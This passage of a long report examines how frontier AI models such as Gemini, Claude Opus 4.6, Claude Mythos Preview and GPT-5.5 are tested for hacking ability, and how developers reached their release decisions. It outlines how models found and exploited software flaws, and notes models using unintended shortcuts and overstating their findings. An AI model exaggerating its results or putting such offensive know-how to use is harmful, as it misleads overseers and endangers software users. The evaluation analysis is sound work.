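The arrangement is riskier when a developer uses the score to decide whether a model is dangerous. If Irregular's scenarios were unrealistically hard, or missed some skill that real attackers need, every developer's result would be off in the same direction. The models might still be ranked correctly, but all the companies would underestimate the danger, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Outsiders would struggle to notice the problem because they can't inspect CyScenarioBench's code. Researchers found the scoring errors in CVE-Bench partly because its code was public.

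Irregular's relationship with its clients also deserves some scrutiny. Anthropic was a paying customer, and Irregular says in its account of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet tests that it contributed to the design, implementation and analysis of Anthropic's private suite, and that it found the model "responsibly secure". There is no sign that Irregular shaded this result, and the model struggled with medium tasks in Anthropic's own figures.

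A second, independent set of tests would help guard against quirks in Irregular's scenarios, and UK AISI's ranges partly serve that purpose. When a model does well on both, its success is unlikely to be due to those quirks.

Irregular's next benchmark will depend more on Irregular's own judgment. *FrontierCyber* describes tests on real phones, databases and networks, with no planted flaws and no hint of where to look. This adds the missing measure of whether models can discover flaws themselves. But nobody knows in advance how hard such a task is, so Irregular estimates the difficulty beforehand and revises it after seeing what models do, partly through expert review. *FrontierCyber* mentions avoiding alerts and monitoring only as a possible extension, so the first version may leave that skill unmeasured for every developer that uses it.

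The scores will also go out of date quickly. A task can become harder once the vendor patches the flaw involved, or easier once the flaw is public. Irregular therefore warns against comparing a model tested in June with one tested in September, even on the same tasks. For a fair comparison, rival developers would have to submit their models at the same time, or Irregular would have to retest the older models whenever a new one appeared.

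## Vulnerability hunting by Google and Anthropic beside their safety verdicts

Google and Anthropic have both reported using AI to find serious zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in real software. Google began looking in 2024, but its safety reports concluded that its Gemini models had not reached the company's critical threshold for hacking. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days and put the model on general release the same day.

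The announcements and the safety verdicts are mostly compatible, because an attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it and get past other defences. The verdicts also rely on different evidence from the announcements. Google judged its models mainly on hacking puzzles, and Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for Opus 4.6 to reach.

### Big Sleep and the Gemini verdicts

Big Sleep is an AI agent that grew out of Naptime, the scaffold Google used to retest models on Meta's benchmark. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that the agent, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, had made its first real find, a flaw in the database program SQLite. People chose the starting points by collecting recent changes to SQLite's code and removing the trivial ones by hand. They then asked the agent to look for related problems that might remain.

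In the successful run, the agent read one of these changes and guessed that SQLite might mishandle certain search conditions. The first test needed a missing add-on and failed, so the agent rewrote it to use a built-in feature. SQLite then crashed, though from a slightly different bug than the one the agent was testing for. SQLite uses −1 as a special marker in a field that normally holds a column number, and one function did not handle that value, so it could write outside its assigned memory. An attacker could probably exploit this. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before it appeared in an official release.

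Google Project Zero called these results "highly experimental". It thought a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash) tailored to the target would probably work at least as well, though an ordinary fuzzer missed this flaw in 150 hours of processor time. Google did not report what the search cost or how many code changes the agent examined, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

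Google made bigger claims in 2025. In July, it announced that Big Sleep had found a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about. Google's *A summer of security* describes this as probably the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. On 4 August, Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found and reported, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), a statement to Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum.

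Three days before that announcement, Google published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which concluded that the model had reached neither of the two cyber thresholds the company used at the time. The verdicts on the models released before and after it were similar.

| Model | Date of report | Main test results | Critical threshold | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
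| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Half of the hard "key skills" puzzles | Not reached | Reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 4 of 12 hard key-skills puzzles; 3 of 13 hard Hack The Box puzzles | Not reached | Reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12 hard key-skills puzzles; 0 of 13 complete attacks | Not reached | Reached |

Google had made some of the puzzles harder since June, so Deep Think's lower score does not mean it was worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

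The alert threshold is an early warning that a model may be approaching the critical level. When Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a large increase in cyber ability, Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, according to Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini 2.5*. Google was therefore already treating its models' hacking ability as a concern before it announced the batch of 20 flaws, though the verdict "not reached" doesn't show this on its own.

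The key-skills puzzles cover reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded in any of 10 to 200 attempts. Two of Gemini 3 Pro's 11 solutions used unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts counted them because they thought the model could probably have solved those puzzles properly. The 13 complete attacks came from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private suite. None of these tests involved searching well-maintained software for previously unknown flaws.

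### Opus 4.6 and the missing threshold

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) attributes the figure of more than 500 zero-days to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. Axios's *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the team gave the model Python, debuggers and fuzzers but no specific instructions or specialist knowledge. People inside or outside Anthropic then confirmed each flaw. Tech Newsday's *Claude 4.6 exposes 500+ high-severity security flaws in open-source code* (2026) lists Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF among the affected software. It also reports that the model worked without extra tools, which seems to conflict with Axios's account.

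Anthropic's work on Firefox is easier to assess. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search in which Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. Three Anthropic researchers checked it before filing a report, and by then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send all of them in bulk without checking each one. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and filed 112 reports, about one in five of which turned out to describe a vulnerability. Because Mozilla made the final judgment, this count of vulnerabilities is more reliable than if Anthropic alone had checked the reports.

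Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 does not conclude that the model fell short of a cyber threshold. Anthropic wrote that its policy "does not define a formal capability threshold for cyber risks" at any safety level. The Frontier Model Forum had listed that policy's description of dangerous hacking ability alongside other companies' thresholds, but Anthropic treated hacking as something to keep assessing. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had "meaningfully improved cyber capabilities" that could help both attackers and defenders.

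Anthropic also wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its cyber tests. This was true of Cybench, where the model solved every task at least once in 30 attempts and averaged 93% per attempt. (Anthropic later gave an average of 100% on a set with two fewer tasks, but removing two tasks can't explain the whole difference.) The claim was less obviously true of other tests. Opus 4.6 scored 66% on CyberGym and solved five of seven puzzles about exploiting programs on a remote server. Anthropic acknowledged that the model had failed many of the most advanced tasks, so it had not mastered hacking even though the tests could no longer measure progress well.

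### Expert help and the scale of the search

The contrast may arise because companies give a model more help when they want to show it off than when they test its safety. This explanation fits Big Sleep fairly well. Professional bug hunters built its scaffold, and in 2024 they also chose the code changes it examined. In July 2025, according to The Record, Google's human analysts had already found signs that attackers were preparing a zero-day. The safety tests used a plainer agent with a command line, Python and web search. They allowed many attempts, but even 200 attempts with a basic agent do not make up for the lack of a specialised one.

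It fits Opus 4.6 less well, since the model had ordinary tools and no special instructions. Anthropic reports that CAISI also used the model to find several new flaws in open- and closed-source software during a one-week assessment, although CAISI's experts worked alongside it for part of that time. Meserole points out that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had already found 15 zero-days in 2025 with older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

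The size of the search probably matters more than the expert help. In Firefox, Opus 4.6 found about one vulnerability for every 270 files it scanned. A model with that success rate on a benchmark would look useless, but a bug hunter can ignore the files where nothing turns up, as long as false alarms are easy to weed out. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because most files probably contain no serious flaw, whereas every benchmark task has a solution. Still, readers can learn little about a model's skill from a headline number like 500 unless the developer also reports how much code the model searched and at what cost.

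### From a flaw to an attack

Anthropic's own follow-up test is the best evidence that finding flaws is only part of an attack. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox and asked it to exploit them, which meant reading and writing a file on the target computer. It exploited two of them in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Even those exploits worked only because the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised part of the browser can do.

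The researchers concluded that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than exploiting them, and that finding them cost about a tenth as much. They argued that this gave defenders the advantage, but doubted that it would last. A month later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was one of the main reasons for restricting its release. Anthropic released a model that was good at finding flaws and restricted one that could also exploit them, which is consistent even without a formal threshold.

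Google's evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2024, Big Sleep found a vulnerability and produced a crash and a bug report, but not a working exploit. A year later, Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard puzzles that tested individual skills but completed none of the 13 full attacks.

This explanation is less reassuring if the attacker is an expert. A government hacking team can write its own exploits but may lack a steady supply of unknown flaws. The worst case Anthropic describes in the system card is a model that lets poorly resourced states operate like top hacking groups, most likely by discovering highly novel vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues called leading models "world-class vulnerability researchers". By Anthropic's own account, then, Opus 4.6 had gone a long way towards the first part of that scenario, discovering the vulnerabilities.

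### What Google's threshold asks

Google's thresholds are based on the cost or harm of attacks, so a model could find many flaws without reaching a threshold. In August 2025, Google's uplift threshold required a model to help significantly with high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost at least tenfold.

That is a very demanding test for a skill that speeds up only one stage of an attack. If a model made finding a flaw free, the cost of the attack would fall only by the share spent on that stage. For the cost to fall tenfold, finding the flaw would have to account for at least 90% of it.

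But an average saving can hide a large change for some attackers, such as a gang that could never have afforded a zero-day before.

By November 2025, Google had replaced the tenfold figure with a test of whether the model adds expected harm on a severe scale. To apply it, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Google did not include those estimates in its report, or say how much it thought Gemini 3 Pro would save an attacker. Outsiders can see that the model solved 11 puzzles and failed 13 attacks, but not how Google used those results to judge harm.

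This explanation does not apply to Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. Anthropic's verdict was about capability, and its announcement supported that verdict.

### Critics of the announcements and the verdicts

SecurityWeek was sceptical of Google's claim to have stopped an attack in July 2025. Google refused to give it technical details, and it was unclear what Google's analysts had told Big Sleep or how they knew that attackers were about to use the flaw. SecurityWeek could find no reports of anyone exploiting SQLite flaws in real attacks, and the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed none. One would expect this whether Google had stopped an attack in time or no attack had been imminent. The flaw was real, but it is doubtful how much credit the AI deserves.

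Some readers dismissed the 500 flaws Anthropic reported as advertising. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whose response Willison (2026) reposted, replied that the researchers he talks to take the results seriously. He thought finding flaws suits language models unusually well because it involves recognising known patterns and tests give quick feedback. He also saw no reason for such rich companies to fake results they could afford to pay for. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by lebovic (2026) agreed that Anthropic's post was light on detail and read like marketing, but considered Opus 4.6 a real step up, saying the model had found them a genuine vulnerability after more than 100 actions without human prompting.

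The marketing objection is weaker for Firefox, because Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate the flaws in its own browser. But an accurate announcement can still be good advertising, and Ben Asher and colleagues mention in the same post Claude Code Security, a product for finding and fixing vulnerabilities that Anthropic was starting to offer customers.

Other critics thought Anthropic's safety process was too weak for what the company had found. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's response to cyber risk was left to its own discretion because its tests were saturated and it had no threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued more broadly in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's models were improving faster than its formal tests, and that the company was basically proceeding "on the basis of vibes".

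Anthropic had conceded much of this in the system card. It wrote that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress, and promised harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse even without a formal threshold. It also introduced new safeguards and warned that it might block malicious traffic in real time, which would somewhat hinder legitimate researchers. The blog post *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* expresses doubt that such safeguards can work, partly because attackers can go to other providers. If that is right, Anthropic's safeguards would mainly keep its own model from adding to the overall risk, and would do less to reduce it.

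The critics are right that discretion is a weakness. Anthropic responded to what it had found, but its policy did not require it to. If it had done nothing, outsiders could not have pointed to a broken commitment.

### Real findings as evidence

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic cited real findings from a search for zero-days as evidence that the model was more useful for discovering vulnerabilities at scale. It relied more heavily on such searches for Mythos Preview, which SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* credits with finding 271 Firefox flaws. Anthropic said it had previously tracked these skills with benchmarks but now assessed the model by having it look for new zero-days.

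By June 2026, Anthropic had also turned this kind of search into a repeatable test. According to Epoch AI, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 includes a private benchmark of finding and exploiting flaws, based on OSS-Fuzz, a project that runs fuzzers on open-source software. Models are easier to compare on a fixed benchmark than by counting flaws in whatever software each team searched, although outsiders can't run this one. OpenAI has also used searches of real software as part of its case for rating GPT-5.5 below Critical.

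Google has been slower to connect its findings with its verdicts. The cyber sections of its reports on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro do not mention Big Sleep. Google's verdict on the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was again that it had reached the alert threshold but not the critical one, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google could reasonably keep Big Sleep separate, since its results depend on a specialised scaffold as well as on Gemini, but those results are also some of the best evidence Google has about what its models can do with a good scaffold.

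## Claude Mythos Preview: one model, several assessments

Opus 4.6 found many flaws in Firefox but could rarely exploit them. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could do both. By mid-June, UK AISI, academics, security companies, software maintainers and Epoch AI had all published evidence about the model. Some described a major advance, while others thought it was no better than GPT-5.5 or the scanners they already used. Much of the disagreement arose because they tested different versions of the model, or because some tested how well it exploits flaws and others tested how well it finds them.

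### Anthropic's claims

On the day of the announcement, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user told it to. For one browser, it combined four flaws into an attack that got through two layers of sandboxing. For FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, it wrote an exploit that gives an attacker with no account on a machine complete control of it. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning.

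The researchers used a simple scaffold. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and separate copies then worked through the files in order of rating. A final copy read each report and discarded the trivial ones. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other flaws. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

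In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, compared with twice for Opus 4.6. According to the system card, the model made five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, and 72% of the 250 attempts succeeded. Nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from, so the 181 exploits don't represent 181 different ways into Firefox. Mythos Preview still exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6, and it stayed well ahead when Anthropic removed the two it used most. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* calls the jump real but narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic designed and ran the test and took away the browser's sandbox.

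In another internal test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of the documents describing the flaws. These short fingerprints will let Anthropic prove later that it had the documents at the time. It promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

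Professional contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. On that basis, Carlini and colleagues estimated that Mythos Preview had found more than a thousand critical flaws. The 198 reports may not be typical, because Anthropic sends contractors its most serious findings first. Help Net Security warns that anyone who prioritized fixes by the model's ratings would have wrongly put some flaws first.

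Anthropic also reported failures. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the software that separates customers' virtual machines in a data centre but could not write a working exploit for it. An outside tester reported that an early version of the model found no new exploits in a properly configured, fully patched sandbox.

Some coverage went further than Anthropic had. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that the model could break into "almost any computer on Earth". He withdrew that claim in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. He pointed out that a model may find serious flaws in a system without being able to combine enough of them to break in, and that only the best state-backed hackers have shown they can break into iPhones remotely.

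Anthropic's system card concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low", but this conclusion covers only the subjects of the company's scaling policy, which don't include hacking. It therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgment that the model was too dangerous to release.

### UK AISI tests two versions

UK AISI published its first results later in April. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert CTFs on an average attempt. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them.

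It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI cautioned that this failure might not mean the model is weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers.

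UK AISI's findings on Mythos Preview are compatible with Anthropic's account, though they sound much milder, because the two focused on different abilities. UK AISI tested whether the model could carry out a long attack using familiar weaknesses, and concluded that it could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Anthropic's boldest claims were about discovering new weaknesses in well-maintained software.

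In May, UK AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and has not completed Cooling Tower.

Anthropic had given its partners the newer checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. UK AISI's April results were therefore for a weaker model than the one Anthropic was withholding.

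### Why GPT-5.5 looked equal

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, outsiders could compare it only with the early version of Mythos Preview on UK AISI's tests. On the expert CTFs, GPT-5.5's score of 66.7%, reported in OpenAI's system card, was within the margin of error of Mythos Preview's 73%. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5's May result exactly matched Mythos Preview's April result.

Willison and Schneier were therefore right about the early version, which Epoch AI also judged very close to GPT-5.5. The mistake was to assume that the version Anthropic had withheld was no better. Few readers would have known there were two versions, because both had the same name.

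Saturated benchmarks such as Cybench also hid the difference. On CyberGym, which is close to saturated too, Mythos Preview scored 83%, up from 67% for Opus 4.6. UK AISI had the same problem with the self-contained tasks it uses to track progress over time. Even with a low token budget, Mythos Preview always solved the six longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and all six once UK AISI lifted the token limit, so without the limit these tasks can't show which model is better.

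Another reason, according to Wiblin, is that the benchmarks in the comparison did not measure the ability to discover serious new flaws in important software, which was what had first alarmed people. Two models that solve puzzles equally well could differ a lot in this ability.

### ExploitBench and XBOW

The gap was much clearer on ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine are difficult even for professionals to exploit. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher to submit a working exploit for each one. In *ExploitBench*'s main set of trials, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, while the publicly available models mostly got no further than limited control inside V8.

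Cheng and colleagues give a slightly higher total of 21 because they include a second set of trials, in which the scaffold prompted models to continue if they stopped early. No other model achieved arbitrary code execution in either set, though one other model on the scoreboard did so on two flaws using a proprietary scaffold.

Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, examined some of the attempts. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the approach the model used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

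Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, which is a reason for some caution, but it gave the full transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. Each attempt on the benchmark ends after a fixed number of turns, so that a developer's prices don't affect its model's score. This makes sense for measuring capability, but the result doesn't show how many exploits an attacker could get from GPT-5.5 for the same money.

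On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of the 898 tasks within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. When exploits of any flaw counted, the totals were 226 and 36. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of the tasks are possible, so 157 is about a quarter of the solvable tasks.

XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, compared Mythos Preview with other models on its own private tests. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, called Mythos Preview "a major advance", especially at finding possible vulnerabilities in source code. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer with access to the source code. On XBOW's web benchmark, Mythos Preview's odds of success were nearly 11 to 1, compared with about 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5.

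This last gap looks larger in odds than in percentages. The odds correspond to success rates of about 92% and 88%, so out of 100 flaws, Mythos Preview would miss about eight and GPT-5.5 about twelve. A company trying to find every flaw in its website would care about the extra four, but an attacker who needs only one way in might not. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was larger when the models had only source code to work from and no running website to probe.

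XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced results equal to or better than Mythos Preview's at a lower cost. According to SecurityWeek, XBOW's tests also showed that Mythos Preview was less impressive at confirming that an exploit worked and tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. Anthropic had invited XBOW to test the model early, and because XBOW builds on such models, it has reason to stay on good terms with their developers. Still, it advised using a mixture of models, often including a competitor's.

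The table sets the main results for the two models side by side. The ExploitBench row combines both sets of trials.

| Test | Version of Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI expert CTFs, average attempt | Early | 73% | 66.7% |
| The Last Ones, April | Early | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | Partners' version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May | Partners' version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
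| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | Partners' version | 21 of 41 | 0 of 41 with the shared scaffold |
| XBOW web benchmark | Early access; exact version unclear | About 92% | About 88% |

### Epoch AI's index

In June, Epoch AI built a single index of hacking ability from about fifteen benchmarks, including Cybench, CVE-Bench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, XBOW's test and the ranges built by UK AISI and OpenAI. It adapted the method behind its general index of AI capability, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can place models on the same scale even if they did not all take the same tests. Epoch AI also adjusted for faulty or impossible tasks by treating 95% as a perfect score on CyberGym and 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym.

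It then compared each new model with the trend since early 2025. The partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), meaning that at the earlier pace no model would have scored so highly until about November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because it came out a little over two weeks after Mythos Preview, these estimates put it behind by about three and a half months of progress at the earlier pace. The intervals overlap, so the true gap could be considerably smaller.

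Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to four sets of tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, UK AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, in which a model tries to steal simulated money from smart contracts (programs that hold funds on a blockchain). Anthropic ran the model on three of the four and helped create SCONE-bench. The SCONE-bench scores may also not be comparable, because Epoch AI describes a benchmark of 405 contracts but Mythos Preview's perfect score seems to come from an updated set of only 12. On the other hand, the index doesn't count the model's completion of Cooling Tower, because UK AISI did not publish the average number of steps it completed there.

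None of this seems likely to overturn Epoch AI's main conclusion that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws and was much better at it than GPT-5.5. ExploitBench alone is strong evidence for that.

Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. It had no good benchmark, so it counted the vulnerabilities that companies using Mythos Preview made public. Across 21 notable organisations, the number rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model. They may have found more flaws because they searched harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

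The model's skill at exploitation makes its searches more useful, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from investigating a false alarm. Epoch AI thinks much of the practical improvement consists of fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. But XBOW complains that the model exaggerates the importance of its findings, which suggests that the improvement in judging severity is less certain.

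Epoch AI may have understated the evidence on finding flaws by treating XBOW's benchmark as a test of exploitation. The Decoder presents the same odds as a measure of how well models detect vulnerabilities. If The Decoder is right, the odds are some of the best direct evidence that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws, though not by much. Epoch AI could not confirm the details of the benchmark with XBOW.

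### Firefox and curl

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148, according to The Decoder. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite security researcher, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

Total security fixes in Firefox rose from 25 in January to 423 in April. Wiblin concluded that Mythos Preview and a better scaffold had each made a large difference, because fixes had already risen to about 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla had the better scaffold and Opus 4.6. His conclusion is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if Mozilla had run both models on the same version of Firefox with the same budget.

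The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much less impressed. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg wrote that Mythos Preview had reported five vulnerabilities, but only one turned out to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. He called the excitement about the model a marketing stunt and saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the AI tools he had used before. Those tools had found a dozen or more between them, although he conceded that they may have had easier flaws to find.

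Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, and it does far less than a browser, so it offers attackers fewer openings. Mythos Preview may have found little in it because few vulnerabilities were left. Epoch AI similarly suggested that earlier tools had already found everything the model would otherwise have caught.

Later discoveries count against that defence. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low, which a community effort had found after the Mythos Preview scan. One was 25 years old, so it was already in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. AISLE, a startup that sells automated vulnerability hunting, says it found six flaws in curl after that scan. These discoveries show that one scan by Mythos Preview can miss a lot. They don't prove that other tools are better,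 because the community may have searched for much longer than Mythos Preview did.

The two cases are compatible if Mythos Preview is strong at finding bugs but its results depend on the target and the effort spent. Neither case shows how much better it is than other models, because nobody tested another model on the same code with the same budget at the same time.

The other partners' reports add less. Cloudflare, which protects websites, counted 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and had fewer false alarms than with human testers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the latest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Both companies had privileged access to Anthropic's model as partners, and both sell protection against attacks, which gives them a commercial reason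 to take AI hacking seriously in public.

### Could small models have found the same flaws?

AISLE also challenged Anthropic's examples. It gave eight cheaper models, some small and open-weight, the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully identified the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and another partly identified it. Many sceptics cited this as evidence that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Schneier similarly called a smaller, cheaper model "just as good" if the user supplied more scaffolding.

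The OpenBSD flaw shows how much help AISLE's models had. When a computer running OpenBSD sends data to another, it keeps a list of the gaps in what the other has received. An incoming message can close the only gap on the list while also reporting a new one. OpenBSD then tries to attach the new gap to an entry it has just deleted, and the machine crashes.

The message needs a starting number that is both low enough to close the old gap and high enough to open a new one. No number in the valid range is both, but OpenBSD never checked that the starting number was in that range. Because the numbers wrap round when they get too large, like a car's odometer, a number about two billion away from the real data passes both tests.

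AISLE's researchers told the models to consider how the comparisons behave when the numbers wrap around, which is the hardest part of the discovery. Most of the models still failed. Mythos Preview had received only the source code and a request to find a vulnerability.

AISLE claimed less than some of its readers suggested. It argued that a good scaffold could narrow the search and pass small pieces of suspicious code to a cheap model, which could then recover much of the same analysis. In a follow-up, it rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw this way with models such as GPT-5.4-nano, but it did not report doing the same for OpenBSD. AISLE did not ask any model to build a working exploit, and it accepted that this might require a model as capable as Mythos Preview. It also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because it sells a scaffold and benefits if customers believe that the scaffold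 matters more than the model.

Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, repeated the test without the hints. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None of them identified either flaw, and they still mostly failed when Semgrep told them which function to look at. Recognising a flaw after a hint is much easier than finding it without one.

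But Semgrep's result does not show that older models could never have found these flaws. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw in a series of a thousand runs, and a short test would usually miss a flaw that a model finds only once in several hundred attempts. Semgrep also tested GPT-5.4, not GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) names Semgrep as a partner, which is unlikely to have biased Semgrep towards Anthropic. However, Semgrep competes with AISLE for customers who want their code checked.

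A fair test would give Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and a cheap model in AISLE's scaffold the same code and budget, without hints, and count the confirmed flaws and false alarms each reported.

### Two release decisions

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. It monitored how they used the model but did not block risky requests, since defenders often need to make them.

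Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to paying users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. But OpenAI restricted what they could do with it. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit even for a published vulnerability. Verified defenders can use a version that will write the exploit but will not run it against a live outside system. In May, OpenAI also gave a small group of defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will run exploits against such systems. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and does not claim it is much more capable.

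The companies' private tests help explain their different release decisions. In OpenAI's multi-day searches of real software, GPT-5.5 found promising memory flaws and sometimes gained limited control over a program, but it struggled to decide which leads to pursue and to turn a crash into something an attacker could control. Mythos Preview's advantage on ExploitBench was in turning crashes into control. The decisions are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem from the puzzle scores, because Anthropic withheld a model that could finish exploits and OpenAI released one that usually could not.

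Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies would also have treated Mythos Preview differently. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. But Anthropic's claims about operating systems and browsers sound close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, so OpenAI might well have had to give such a model that rating.

Some sceptics argued that Anthropic must have exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 was just as capable and its release had caused no catastrophe. This would not follow even if the models had been equal. Wiblin points out that OpenAI's safeguards may have worked, that many break-ins stay hidden for a long time, and that criminals can be slow to adopt new tools. He adds that equal ability at two companies would be more worrying, because it would mean that dangerous skills were spreading faster.

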